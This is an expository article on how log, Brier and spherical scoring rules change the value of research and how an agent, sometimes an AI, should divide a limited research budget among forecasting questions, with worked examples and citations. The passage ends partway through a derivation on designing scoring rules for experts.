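# How Log, Brier and Spherical Scoring Rules Affect Which Questions an AI Investigates

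## Scoring rules and the value of research

Suppose an agent (a person or an AI system) has ten forecasting questions to answer and time to research three of them. It answers each question with a probability, and a formula scores those probabilities once the outcomes are known. Statisticians have studied such formulas since about 1950, mostly to make honest reporting a forecaster's best strategy. But the formula also affects how much each question is worth researching, so two agents with the same beliefs and the same amount of time may do best to study different questions if different formulas score them.

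An agent's *credence* in an answer is the probability she gives it. In an example from Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024), Ada is 65% sure that it will rain, so her credence in rain is 0.65. Her *prior* is her credence before a study, and her *posterior* is her credence after it. A *scoring rule* is a formula that takes the probability she reports and the actual outcome and returns a number. Here a higher number is always better, though *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most recent papers treat the score as a loss, so lower is better.

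Nothing so far requires Ada to report her true credence of 0.65. Suppose her score is the probability she gave to whatever happened. Her expected score is 0.545 if she reports 0.65 but 0.65 if she reports 1, so she does better by feigning certainty. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) reject this "linear" score for that reason in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, despite its intuitive appeal. A rule is *strictly proper* if only reporting one's true credence maximises the expected score.

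### Three strictly proper rules

Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, counts the following among the most popular strictly proper rules.

- The *log score* is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened.
- The *Brier score*, also called quadratic, is for a yes/no question 1 minus the squared gap between the reported probability of yes and the outcome, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no.
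- The *spherical score* is the probability given to what happened, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of all the answers.

An agent that reports 70% for yes gets these scores:

| Rule | If yes | If no | Expected, at credence 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | ln 0.7 = −0.357 | ln 0.3 = −1.204 | −0.611 |
| Brier | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 | 0.790 |
| Spherical | 0.7 / 0.762 = 0.919 | 0.3 / 0.762 = 0.394 | 0.762 |

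Numbers in different rows can't be compared, because each rule has its own units. The Brier and spherical scores run from 0 to 1. The log score has a maximum of 0 and no minimum. An agent that gave the actual outcome a probability of 1% scores −4.6, and one that gave it 0.1% scores −6.9. Even within one rule, the units are a convention. Bickel cites a proof by Toda that a linear rescaling of a strictly proper rule leaves it strictly proper, and the Brier score in Gneiting and Raftery's paper changes twice as much as the one used here for the same change in forecast.

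### The expected-score curve

Write G(p) for the score that an honest agent with credence p expects. For a yes/no question this is p times the score for yes plus (1 − p) times the score for no, which works out as follows:

- log: G(p) = p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)
- Brier: G(p) = 1 − p(1 − p)
- spherical: G(p) = √(p² + (1 − p)²)

Each curve is lowest at even odds (−0.693, 0.75 and 0.707) and rises to the rule's maximum at certainty on either side. Each is also convex, meaning that a straight line joining any two points on the curve lies above the curve between those points.

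Gneiting and Raftery prove, generalising earlier results by McCarthy and Savage, that a scoring rule meeting a mild regularity condition is strictly proper exactly when its expected-score curve is strictly convex. For example, the Brier curve has height 0.79 and slope 0.4 at p = 0.7. The tangent at that point has height 0.91 at p = 1 and 0.51 at p = 0, which are the two Brier scores in the table. Its height at any credence q is the score an agent with that credence expects if it reports 0.7. Because the curve is strictly convex, it lies above the tangent everywhere except where they touch, so misreporting always lowers the expected score. An agent whose credence is 0.9 expects 0.91 if it reports 0.9 and 0.87 if it reports 0.7.

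### What a study is worth

The *value of a study* is the expected score after the study minus the expected score without it, before any costs:

value = E[G(posterior)] − G(prior)

The E stands for an average over the possible findings, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it beforehand.

Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.7 that a bill will become law by June. It could find out whether the committee chair backs the bill, which it thinks is 50% likely. If the chair does, its credence will rise to 0.9, and if not, it will fall to 0.5. These posteriors must average 0.7, because an agent that expected its credence to rise should already have raised it. Learning the chair's position is worth (0.91 + 0.75)/2 − 0.79 = 0.04 under the Brier score, 0.102 under the log score and 0.045 under the spherical score.

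Under the log score, this quantity is called *information gain*. G is then the negative of Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory, so the value of a study equals the expected fall in entropy. In 1956 the statistician Lindley proposed a measure of this kind for experiments meant to produce knowledge rather than guide a decision. A post on the forum LessWrong, *lmsr subsidy parameter is the price of information*, derives the same identity for prediction markets that run on a log score, showing that a trader's expected gain from learning a fact is proportional to the information that fact carries about the question.

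None of the three values is negative, because the curves are convex. On any of them, a straight line joining the points at the two posteriors, 0.5 and 0.9, lies above the curve between those points. The expected score after the study is the height of the line at its midpoint, directly above the prior, and the expected score without the study is the height of the curve there. The argument extends to more than two findings by Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives the proof in this form. For a strictly proper rule, the value is zero only when the agent is certain that no finding would move its credence.

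This is a guarantee about expectations. In any single case true evidence can mislead, and in the example it does so fairly often:

| Finding | Outcome | Chance | Brier score without study | With study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair in favour | Law | 45% | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Chair in favour | No law | 5% | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Chair not in favour | Law | 25% | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Chair not in favour | No law | 25% | 0.51 | 0.75 |

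Three times in ten, the agent would have scored better if it had learned nothing. But its expected gains exceed its expected losses by 0.04. Pettigrew gives an example with three possible answers, in which someone has credence 10% in sun, 40% in wind and 50% in rain. It is sunny, and they learn that it is either sunny or windy. Their credence in sun doubles, but so does their credence in wind, and their Brier score (averaged over the three answers) worsens from 0.593 to 0.573, where higher is better.

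Under a strictly proper rule, an agent expects its current credence to score better than any other fixed credence, yet it expects to score better still by changing its credence through research. Pettigrew says this apparent contradiction often surprises people. The two expectations are consistent because research lets the agent follow a plan that responds to the facts, such as holding 0.9 in some circumstances and 0.5 in others, and strict propriety doesn't imply that a fixed credence beats such a plan.

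### From betting to accuracy

The idea that free evidence has non-negative expected value is older than the theory of scoring rules, and it was originally about choosing actions. In 1931 the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson asked in the journal *Mind* why people prefer probabilities based on more data, when a probability based on less data may be correct relative to that data. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs her answer with coins drawn from a bag. Red coins land heads 80% of the time, blue coins 30%, and a coin drawn at random 50%. To add stakes to this example, suppose two coins in five are red and a bettor must put one unit on heads or tails at even odds. A bettor who doesn't know the coin's colour expects to break even. One who sees the colour first can bet on heads for red and tails for blue, and expects to win 0.48 units per flip.

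Frank Ramsey had reached an analogous result in a two-page note that went unpublished in his lifetime; the philosopher Brian Skyrms found it in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Leonard Savage proved a version independently in 1954. The usual citation is a three-page note by I. J. Good from 1967. Good's proof uses the fact that the sum of separate maxima is never less than the maximum of the sum. This applies because an agent that learns first can pick the best act for each finding, while an agent that does not learn must pick a single act for all of them. Torsell judges Hosiasson's argument substantially similar, though Hosiasson confined it to a special sequence of bets and made assumptions about frequencies that Good did not.

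Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, examined when one study is better than another for every decision maker, whatever is at stake. His answer, which builds on work by Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, is that one study is more informative than another if and only if it gives at least as high an expected value for every continuous convex function of the posterior.

In all of this work, evidence is valuable because it improves choices. Oddie (1997), in *Conditionalization, cogency, and cognitive value*, asked why anyone should run an experiment when little depends on the result, and answered by giving credences a value of their own. If that value satisfies a constraint Oddie calls cogency, which in Pettigrew's presentation becomes strict propriety, learning again has non-negative expected value. On Good's account, a study is worth something only if its findings could change what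 the agent does, while Oddie's account requires only that they could change what the agent thinks. This difference nearly disappears for an agent that works for a score, since choosing a number to report is itself an act and the score is its payoff.

### Conditions of the theorem

The rule "never turn down free information" applies only when gathering the information has no downside for the agent. The philosopher Wheeler describes the supposed exceptions as cases where learning has a hidden downside. Once that downside is identified, the agent faces an ordinary trade-off.

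The possible findings must also form a partition, so that exactly one of them is true and the agent learns that one. If they overlap, learning something true can make the agent less accurate. Pettigrew adapts Timothy Williamson's example of a clock without markings. The hand points to one of four positions, all equally likely, and the agent's glance rules out only the position opposite. Before the glance, the agent's credence that the position is odd is one half. If the hand is at 1, the agent learns that it is at 4, 1 or 2. Only one of these is odd, so the agent's credence in the truth falls to one third, and its Brier score falls from 0.75 to 0.556. By symmetry, the same happens wherever the hand points. Pettigrew reports Miriam Schoenfield's repair, which is to update on the fact of having received that particular evidence. In this example, that fact would reveal the exact position. Whether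 an agent can always update this way is disputed.

Finally, the agent must update by conditioning, which means that its credence after a finding equals its earlier credence conditional on that finding. An agent that overreacts can expect a worse score after learning than before. Suppose the agent in the example moves to 0.99 or 0.2 after hearing about the committee chair, when conditioning would take it to 0.9 or 0.5. These errors worsen its Brier score by 0.049 on average, more than the 0.04 improvement the study would otherwise bring, so it would do better not to ask. The proof also assumes that the agent has precise credences. Bradley and Steele's *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem does not extend to agents with imprecise credences under the plausible existing theories of how such agents decide.

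### What propriety leaves open

Even when every condition but the first holds, the theorem does little to help an agent with time for only three of ten questions choose among them. It shows only that each study's value, before costs, is at least zero, which is a reason to do all ten.

Strict propriety does not determine whether research is worth doing. Doubling every Brier score, as Gneiting and Raftery's version in effect does, keeps the honest report optimal but raises the value of the study of the committee chair from 0.04 to 0.08. If the agent values an hour of research time at the equivalent of 0.05, it should skip the study on the original scale and carry it out on the doubled one, even though both scales are strictly proper.

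Proper scoring rules agree on how to rank some pairs of studies of the same question. Suppose a question is at even odds, and one study would move the agent to 0.8 or 0.2 while another would move it only to 0.6 or 0.4. The first study has the higher expected gain in score under all three rules: 0.09 against 0.01 for Brier, 0.193 against 0.020 for log, and 0.118 against 0.014 for spherical. By Blackwell's result, the same would hold under any other proper rule with a continuous expected-score curve, G, because G is always convex. But this ranking does not determine whether an hour on a question at even odds is worth more than an hour on one at 97%. That depends on how sharply G bends at each prior, which differs among strictly proper rules. An agent can therefore know exactly what to report on all ten questions once its research is over, but it cannot determine how much research to do or which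 questions to spend it on until someone specifies the rule and its scale.

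## How the three rules divide a research budget among questions

An agent can use the formula E[G(posterior)] − G(prior) to value any study whose possible findings it can list. When a study will change the agent's credence only slightly, a simpler formula is nearly as accurate and separates the effect of the scoring rule from the effect of the evidence.

### Curvature

Let p be the prior and q the posterior. If q is close to p, the expected-score curve between them is almost a parabola:

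G(q) ≈ G(p) + G'(p)(q − p) + ½G''(p)(q − p)²

Here G' is the slope of the curve and G'' is its *curvature*, the rate at which the slope changes. Now average both sides over the possible findings. The slope term drops out because the posteriors average to the prior, and the average of (q − p)² is the variance of the posterior. This leaves

value of a study ≈ ½ × G''(p) × variance of the posterior

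The variance measures how far the agent expects the evidence to move its credence. It depends on the study and on the agent's beliefs, but not on how anyone scores the forecast. The scoring rule enters only through G''(p):

| Rule | G''(p) | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1/(p(1 − p)) | 4 | 11.1 | 101 |
| Brier | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Spherical | (p² + (1 − p)²)^(−3/2) | 2.83 | 1.35 | 1.03 |

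All three curves are symmetric, so the figures for 0.1 and 0.01 also hold for 0.9 and 0.99.

In the earlier committee chair example, the posteriors 0.9 and 0.5 have a variance of 0.04 around the prior of 0.7. The approximation gives 0.095 for log, 0.04 for Brier and 0.045 for spherical, compared with exact values of 0.102, 0.04 and 0.045. The approximation is always exact for Brier because the Brier curve is a parabola.

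Machine-learning researchers call the same quantity a "weight function". Both *Composite Binary Losses* (2009) and *On the Universality of the Logistic Loss Function* (2018) relate it to the curvature of the expected-loss curve. An extreme case is the 0-1 loss, which counts only whether a forecast fell on the correct side of one half. Its weight is concentrated at p = ½, so a study has value only if some finding could move the agent's credence across that point.

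To see what the differences in curvature amount to, suppose a safety check will either eliminate a 1% risk or double it to 2%, each with probability one half. Compare it with a study that will move an even-odds question to 51% or 49%. Both move the agent's credence by one percentage point. Under the Brier score they are worth the same, 0.0001. Under the log score the safety check is worth 0.0070 and the other study 0.0002, a ratio of 35. Under the spherical score the safety check is worth only about a third as much as the other study. (The approximation would have put the log ratio at 25. It is less reliable here because doubling a small probability is not a slight change on the log curve.)

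Evidence of a given quality usually moves an extreme credence much less than a middling one. For a prior credence p, the variance of the posterior cannot exceed p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 at 1%. A comparison that holds the movement of credence fixed therefore doesn't show that an agent working for a log score should spend its time on near-certain questions. A fairer comparison would apply the same study at different prior credences.

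### The same study on different questions

The table below does this for three kinds of study. Each entry is relative to an even-odds question under the same rule, so 0.36 means 36% as much.

| Study | Prior or frequency | Log | Brier | Spherical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conclusive answer (value) | 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| | 0.01 | 0.081 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Weak clue (value) | 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.062 |
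| | 0.01 | 0.040 | 0.0016 | 0.0006 |
| Repeated sampling (number of samples) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| | 0.01 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

A *conclusive answer* makes the agent certain, which is too large a change for the curvature approximation. The answer's exact value is the rule's maximum score minus G(p). For the Brier score, this is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and 0.09 at p = 0.1, giving the ratio of 0.36. For the log score, it is the question's Shannon entropy, which is 0.693 at even odds and 0.325 at p = 0.1.

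A *weak clue* here is one that is a fixed number of times likelier to turn up if the answer is yes than if it is no. By Bayes' theorem, the clue multiplies the odds by that number, its likelihood ratio, whatever the agent's starting probability p. The resulting change in probability is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), so the variance of the posterior is roughly proportional to [p(1 − p)]². For example, a source that is right 60% of the time moves a 50% question to 60% or 40%, but a 10% question only to about 14% or 7%. Under the log score, multiplying this variance by the score's curvature cancels one factor of p(1 − p), so the clue's value is roughly proportional to p(1 − p). The Brier score's curvature is constant, so the value is roughly proportional to [p(1 − p)]². The spherical score's curvature declines away from even odds, so the value falls faster than under the Brier score.

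The near-certain question does not come out ahead in either case, even under the log score. If an agent could buy the same study at the same price for any of its ten questions, and could buy only three, it should study the three questions closest to even odds under all three rules. The rules lead to different choices only when the studies differ, for example in quality. Suppose the agent can consult either an 80%-accurate source on an even-odds question or a conclusive source on a 10% question. The imperfect source improves the expected score by 0.193 under the log rule, 0.09 under Brier and 0.118 under spherical, and the conclusive source improves it by 0.325, 0.09 and 0.094. The agent should therefore choose the conclusive source under the log rule and the imperfect source under the spherical rule, and it has no reason to prefer either under the Brier rule.

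### Sampling an unknown frequency

Much research yields evidence a little at a time, so the agent must decide when to stop as well as which question to start with. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, by Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, models a forecaster who must state the probability that a coin will land heads tomorrow. The coin lands heads with unknown probability p, and she starts by treating all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Today she can flip the coin as often as she likes, but each flip costs c. The model resembles ensemble weather forecasting, in which each simulation takes computing time and the forecast probability of rain is roughly the share of simulations in which it rains.

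After n flips with h heads, her credence in heads is q = (h + 1)/(n + 2). One more flip raises it by (1 − q)/(n + 3) if it lands heads, which has probability q, and lowers it by q/(n + 3) if it lands tails. The variance of her next credence is therefore q(1 − q)/(n + 3)². Once n is large, q is close to p and n + 3 is close to n, so by the curvature formula the next flip is worth about

p(1 − p)G''(p) / (2n²)

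A forecaster who looks one flip ahead stops when this falls below c, which happens after about

n = √( p(1 − p)G''(p) / (2c) )

flips. In Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a doctoral thesis that includes this work, a further result shows that planning many flips ahead adds only a vanishing fraction to that number as flips become cheap.

Suppose an agent has 300 samples to divide among several such sources and must make one forecast about each. There is no price per sample, but in the best division the next sample must still be worth the same on every source. Otherwise, the agent could raise its total score by moving a sample from one source to another. *Adaptive Sampling for Estimating Multiple Probability Distributions* (Shekhar, Javidi and Ghavamzadeh, 2019) states the same condition for minimising average error across several distributions. The condition makes p(1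 − p)G''(p)/n² equal for all sources, so n, the number of samples from each source, should be proportional to √(p(1 − p)G''(p)).

The three rules divide the budget among sources with frequencies 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 as follows. Each figure in parentheses is the typical error of the resulting estimate, √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Rule | Frequency 0.5 | Frequency 0.1 | Frequency 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 100 (0.050) | 100 (0.030) | 100 (0.010) |
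| Brier | 167 (0.039) | 100 (0.030) | 33 (0.017) |
| Spherical | 196 (0.036) | 81 (0.033) | 23 (0.021) |

Under the log score, the curvature 1/(p(1 − p)) exactly cancels the p(1 − p) in the formula, so every source gets the same number of samples. Estimating a rare event to a given absolute error takes few samples because the estimate varies little from sample to sample, but the log score heavily penalizes small absolute errors near zero, and the two effects balance. Only the first effect applies under the Brier score, so rare events get fewer samples. Under the spherical score, typical estimation errors are almost equal for probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1.

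An appendix to the full paper, *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (2020), draws the same contrast among rules designed to minimise different kinds of error. The flattest of these rules, which the spherical score resembles, gives a forecaster little reason to distinguish 98% from 99%, but more reason than the others do to distinguish 50% from 51%.

The formula is an approximation meant for large numbers of samples. The proof lets c go to zero and excludes frequencies very close to 0 or 1, although Neyman's simulations show the same qualitative pattern at larger values of c. The least trustworthy entry in the table is the 23 samples at frequency 0.01, because an agent taking that many will see no occurrence of the event about four times in five, and its estimate will then depend largely on its prior. Even 100 samples may be too few for the approximation to be accurate at this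 frequency. Shekhar and colleagues calculate the next term in the expansion for a measure of error closely related to the log score. With 100 samples, this term adds about 17% to the expected error at frequency 0.01, compared with 0.5% at frequency 0.5.

In practice, the agent can't apply the formula directly, because it requires the frequencies the agent is trying to learn. Shekhar and colleagues use an algorithm that samples each source once and then keeps choosing the source whose error could plausibly be the largest, given the data so far. They tested it on two sources with ten possible outcomes each, one uniform and one uneven, using 5,000 samples and 500 trials per setting. For squared error, which corresponds to the Brier score, the algorithm outperformed an equal split, and its advantage was larger when the uneven source was more uneven. For the error measure related to the log score,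 they found no significant difference between the algorithm and an equal split, as the theory predicts.

Their algorithm minimises the worst error among the sources, whereas an agent that wants the highest total score should minimise the sum of the errors. For squared error, minimising the worst error makes the number of samples from each source proportional to p(1 − p) rather than its square root, which would give the three sources above about 214, 77 and 8 samples.

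Under the Brier score, replacing an equal split with 167/100/33 lowers the expected loss from imperfect estimates by 23%. That loss was already small, so the total over all three forecasts falls only from 0.0035 to 0.0027. An agent scored by the log rule that mistakenly used the Brier division would raise its expected loss by about 54%, because it would neglect the rare event.

### Questions with many answers

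For a question with more than two possible answers, the Brier score in this section is 1 minus the sum of the squared gaps over all the answers. The expected-score curves become:

- log: the sum of p ln p over the answers
- Brier: the sum of p²
- spherical: the square root of the sum of p²

On a yes/no question, this summed Brier score changes twice as much as the version used so far. The difference is harmless if every question uses the same version. But a questionnaire that uses the earlier version for yes/no questions and the summed version for the rest halves the reward for researching yes/no questions relative to the others, perhaps unintentionally.

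Settling a question is worth more when it has more equally likely answers, but how much more depends on the rule. Settling a question with ten equally likely answers is worth 3.3 times as much as settling an even-odds yes/no question under the log score, 1.8 times as much under Brier and 2.3 times as much under spherical. As the number of answers increases, the log ratio grows without limit, while the Brier ratio never exceeds 2 and the spherical ratio never exceeds about 3.4.

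Repeated sampling follows a similar pattern. Shekhar and colleagues' leading term for the error related to the log score is (L − 1)/(2n) after n samples from a source with L possible outcomes, whatever their frequencies. By the marginal condition, a ten-outcome source should therefore get three times as many samples as a yes/no source, since √9 = 3. If each source's outcomes are equally frequent, it should get about 1.3 times as many under Brier and about twice as many under spherical.

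The rules can also disagree about which study to run on a single question. Crupi, Nelson and colleagues, in *Generalized Information Theory Meets Human Cognition*, compare measures of uncertainty that include Shannon entropy, which corresponds to the log score, and quadratic entropy, which corresponds to Brier. In one of their examples, three hypotheses have prior probabilities of 0.50, 0.14 and 0.36, and the agent can run one of two tests:

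- Test E leads to (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) with probability 0.62, and otherwise to (0.14, 0.14, 0.72).
- Test F leads to (0.5, 0.5, 0) with probability 0.28, and otherwise to (0.5, 0, 0.5).

| Rule | Value of E | Value of F | Better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.203 | 0.296 | F |
| Brier | 0.158 | 0.101 | E |
| Spherical | 0.115 | 0.075 | E |

Test F always rules out one hypothesis and leaves the other two equally likely, while test E always produces a clear favourite without ruling any out. Crupi and colleagues explain that quadratic entropy gives particular weight to one hypothesis prevailing, and that this matters less for Shannon entropy if the evidence eliminates other hypotheses. The spherical score must agree with Brier in this example because each test's sum of squared probabilities is the same whatever its result, and taking square roots doesn't change which test has the larger sum.

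Crupi and colleagues found the example by searching with a computer for cases in which two measures disagree as strongly as possible. On their scale of disagreement, this pair of tests scores only 0.09, while the strongest conflict they report between Shannon entropy and another measure scores 0.56. The search could have missed stronger cases, but it suggests that log and Brier seldom disagree sharply about which test to run on a question with three answers. (Which tests people choose in such situations is a matter for laboratory studies.)

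The three rules can lead to different rankings of studies even when a question has only two answers. Suppose an agent's credence in yes is 0.5 on a yes/no question. One study has a 20% chance of ruling out yes and otherwise raises that credence to 0.625. A second study moves it to 0.75 or 0.25 with equal probability. The posteriors have the same variance, so under Brier both studies are worth 0.0625 on the yes/no version of the score. The first study is worth more than the second under log (0.164 against 0.131) and less under spherical (0.076 against 0.083).

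### The wording of a question

The value of the same evidence can depend on how someone words the question. Crupi and colleagues illustrate this with a card drawn at random from a standard deck. Learning the card's suit fully answers "which suit?" but only narrows "which card?" from 52 possibilities to 13.

| Rule | Gain if the question is "which suit?" | Gain if it is "which card?" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
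| Log | ln 4 = 1.386 | ln 52 − ln 13 = 1.386 | 1 |
| Brier | 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 | 1/13 − 1/52 = 0.058 | 13 |
| Spherical | 1 − 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/√13 − 1/√52 = 0.139 | 3.6 |

In both versions, learning the suit multiplies the probability of the true answer by four. The expected gain in log score depends only on that ratio, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Uncertainty about the card's number or face contributes the same amount to the expected score before and after the agent learns the suit, so it cancels when the agent subtracts one expected score from the other.

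The Brier gain depends on absolute probabilities. Learning the suit raises the probability of the true suit by 0.75, from 1/4 to 1, but raises the probability of the true card by only 0.058, from 1/52 to 1/13. The second gain is 13 times smaller because 13 cards are still possible. The spherical score takes the square root of the same sums, so its gain is √13, or about 3.6, times smaller.

Crupi and colleagues trace the effect to a parameter called the *degree*, one of two that define a large family of entropy measures. When the degree is 1, as for Shannon entropy, a finding is worth the same whether it settles the agent's question or only part of a finer one. When the degree is above 1, the finding is worth more if it settles the question. Quadratic entropy has degree 2. The entropy that corresponds to the spherical score is, up to a constant factor, a member of the same family with degree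 1.5. In the card example, the ratio is 13 raised to the power of the degree minus 1.

Whoever writes the questions therefore also influences what an agent with a limited budget researches. Suppose one question asks which of four parties will lead one country's next government, and another asks which of 52 politicians will be prime minister of a second country. If each country has 52 equally likely candidates, 13 from each of four parties, learning the winning party has the same structure as learning the suit. An agent that could find out the winning party in only one country would choose the country with the party question under Brier or spherical, but would have no reason to prefer either under log.

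### When the scale of a score matters

The comparisons so far are between studies scored by the same rule. Multiplying that rule by ten would multiply every value by ten and leave the comparisons unchanged. An agent with a fixed budget and no other use for its time can therefore ignore the scale of its score, as long as the scale is the same for every question. If the score on one question is doubled, the value of studying that question doubles relative to the rest. In the sampling problem, that question should then get √2 times as many samples as an otherwise identical one.

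The scale does matter when the AI weighs its score against the effort of research, as in the earlier example, where doubling the Brier score made studying the committee chair worth the time. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (2021), which looks for the rules that best reward research that takes effort, requires the expected score to stay within bounds, because otherwise a designer could always strengthen the incentive by scaling up the rule.

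In Neyman and colleagues' formula, the number of flips is proportional to the square root of the scoring rule's scale. Quadrupling every score therefore doubles the number of flips at each frequency, and each frequency's share of the total stays the same.

Comparing how much work the rules induce requires a common scale. Neyman and colleagues set one by requiring that a forecaster who knows nothing and reports one half scores 0, and that one who knows the coin's frequency exactly scores 1 on average over all possible frequencies. The second condition alone would not be enough because, as Neyman's thesis explains, doubling a rule and subtracting 1 keeps the perfect forecaster's average at 1 but doubles the reward for each flip.

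Meeting these conditions requires multiplying the log score by about 5.2, the yes/no Brier score by 12 and the spherical score by about 9.6, and then shifting each by a constant. If a sample costs 0.0002 on this common scale, the agent should take about:

| Rule | Frequency 0.5 | Frequency 0.1 | Frequency 0.01 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 114 | 114 | 114 | 340 |
| Brier | 122 | 73 | 24 | 220 |
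| Spherical | 130 | 54 | 16 | 200 |

Within each row, the proportions are the same as with the fixed budget of 300. The totals now differ, and the log score leads to the most sampling because it gives the agent more reason to sample the rarer events. How much more depends on the normalisation. On the scale above, an agent takes about 55% more samples under log than under Brier. If the scale instead made settling an even-odds question worth 1 point under every rule, the difference would be about 42%. Neyman and colleagues use their normalisation to build an "incentivization index" that ranks rules by the forecaster's eventual error.

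### Unequal costs

With a fixed budget and studies of different lengths, the agent should compare value per hour. The relative values in the first table are therefore also the relative study lengths at which the choice switches. A conclusive answer to a 10% question is worth 0.47 times as much as a conclusive answer to an even-odds question under the log score, 0.36 times as much under Brier and 0.32 times as much under spherical. If it takes 40% as long to find, it offers more value per hour under log but less under the other two. For a 1% question to offer more per hour, the answer must take less than 8.1% as long under log, 4.0% under Brier or 3.4% under spherical. An agent that needs two hours to settle an even-odds question and can rule out a 1% possibility with a six-minute search, which takes 5% as long, should run the search first under log but later under Brier or spherical.

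Ranking studies by value per hour works best when the studies are short relative to the budget. With a few long studies, the agent may do better to choose the combination that fills its time, even if it leaves out the top-ranked study.

Costs have a weaker effect when the agent can divide its effort finely. In the sampling problem, the agent should equalize the marginal value per unit of cost across sources, so the number of samples it takes from each is inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per sample. If samples from one source cost four times as much as those from an otherwise identical source, the agent should take half as many of them, which means spending twice as much on that source.

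### Correlated questions

Some findings bear on several questions at once. If the agent receives a separate score for each question, the value of such a finding is the sum of its values for all of them, so near-certain questions can be worth studying as a group. Suppose the agent can either read a single document that settles several 10% questions or spend the same time settling one even-odds question. The document is the better choice if it settles at least three questions under log or Brier, or at least four under spherical. For 1% questions, the minimum is 13 under log, 26 under Brier and 30 under spherical.

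When two questions are correlated, settling one also reduces the value of settling the other. Suppose an agent gives even odds on whether each of two allied parties will back a bill, and believes there is a 90% chance that both will make the same choice. Settling one question moves the other to 90% or 10%. The first study is therefore worth 1.53 times as much as settling an isolated even-odds question under the log rule, 1.64 times under Brier and 1.68 times under spherical. Settling the second question afterwards is worth only 0.47, 0.36 and 0.32 times as much, respectively. An agent with time for two studies should settle one of the pair and then turn to an unrelated even-odds question, if it has one.

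Clues about the same question interact too, and here the choice of rule can reverse the direction of the effect. In Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less once the agent has others, and complements if each is worth more. The paper proves that clues are always substitutes under the log score if they are conditionally independent, meaning that once the answer is fixed, one clue says nothing further about another. Under the Brier score this can fail. Chen and Waggoner's example has a prior of 0.9 and two such clues, each of which is right 80% of the time:

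| Rule | Value of the first clue | Added value of the second |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.073 | 0.059 |
| Brier | 0.015 | 0.019 |
| Spherical | 0.012 | 0.022 |

Chen and Waggoner explain that one contrary clue is not enough to overturn a strong prior, but two can be. In the example, one clue lowers the agent's credence from 0.9 to 0.69, and a second lowers it to 0.36.

The earlier analysis of weak clues explains why the rules differ. Under log, the value of a weak clue is proportional to p(1 − p). This function is concave, so its average over the credences the agent might hold after one clue is lower than its current value, and a second clue is expected to be worth less than the first. Under Brier, the value is proportional to [p(1 − p)]², which is convex when the agent is fairly sure of the answer (p below about 0.21 or above about 0.79). In those ranges, a first weak clue increases the expected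 value of the second.

As a result, an agent that judges clues one at a time can abandon near-certain questions too early under the Brier score, and even more so under the spherical score. It should also consider what several clues would be worth together. Chen and Waggoner show that when an agent selects information under a budget and the available pieces are substitutes, an efficient algorithm can guarantee at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the best achievable value. Without that condition, no efficient algorithm can guarantee any positive fraction of it in general.

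The difficulty remains under the log score if the clues are not conditionally independent. Suppose the question is whether two committee members voted the same way, and each was equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the other. Learning one member's vote leaves the agent's credence at one half, so it is worth nothing under any of the three rules, while learning both votes settles the question. An agent that always took the single most valuable clue would have no reason to look up either vote.

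## Designing a score that makes an expert do the research

An agent that knows its scoring rule can work out what to study. Whoever sets the rule, called the *principal* in economics, faces the reverse problem. The principal might be a teacher, an investor or a company that runs an AI system. It wants good forecasts but sees only the report and the outcome, not how much research the agent did, so it has to choose a rule that makes the research worth the agent's effort.

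Kent Osband posed this problem in 1989, and Neyman knows of no earlier treatment. In Osband's model, as Liu and Saona (2026) describe it in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, a forecaster can refine a forecast at a constant cost c per unit of precision. Suppose precision is one divided by the expected squared error, and a quadratic score deducts k points per unit of squared error. At precision t, the forecaster loses k/t points on average and spends ct on research. The forecaster minimizes the sum by choosing t = √(k/c), so the principal has to quadruple k to double the precision. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) note in *Optimization of Scoring Rules* that Osband's restrictions on the admissible rules made a quadratic rule the best. Osband also considered a contest that rewards only the forecaster closest to the truth.

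Robert Clemen revisited the problem in 2002, modeling an expert who must choose how many samples to gather before seeing any. Later models let the expert decide after each sample whether to gather another.

### Ranking rules by the error they leave

The coin-flipping model from the previous section is of this later kind. It puts all rules on a common scale, on which an ignorant forecaster scores 0 and a perfect one averages 1. Neyman chose this scale because the principal can expect to pay at most the perfect forecaster's average score. As flips become cheap, the payment approaches that maximum, so rules on this scale cost the principal about the same.

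By the sampling formula, a forecaster who pays c per flip takes about √(p(1 − p)G''(p)/(2c)) flips of a coin with frequency p. The squared error after n flips averages about p(1 − p)/n. Combining the two and averaging over all frequencies gives

expected squared error ≈ √(2c) × ∫ √( x(1 − x)/G''(x) ) dx

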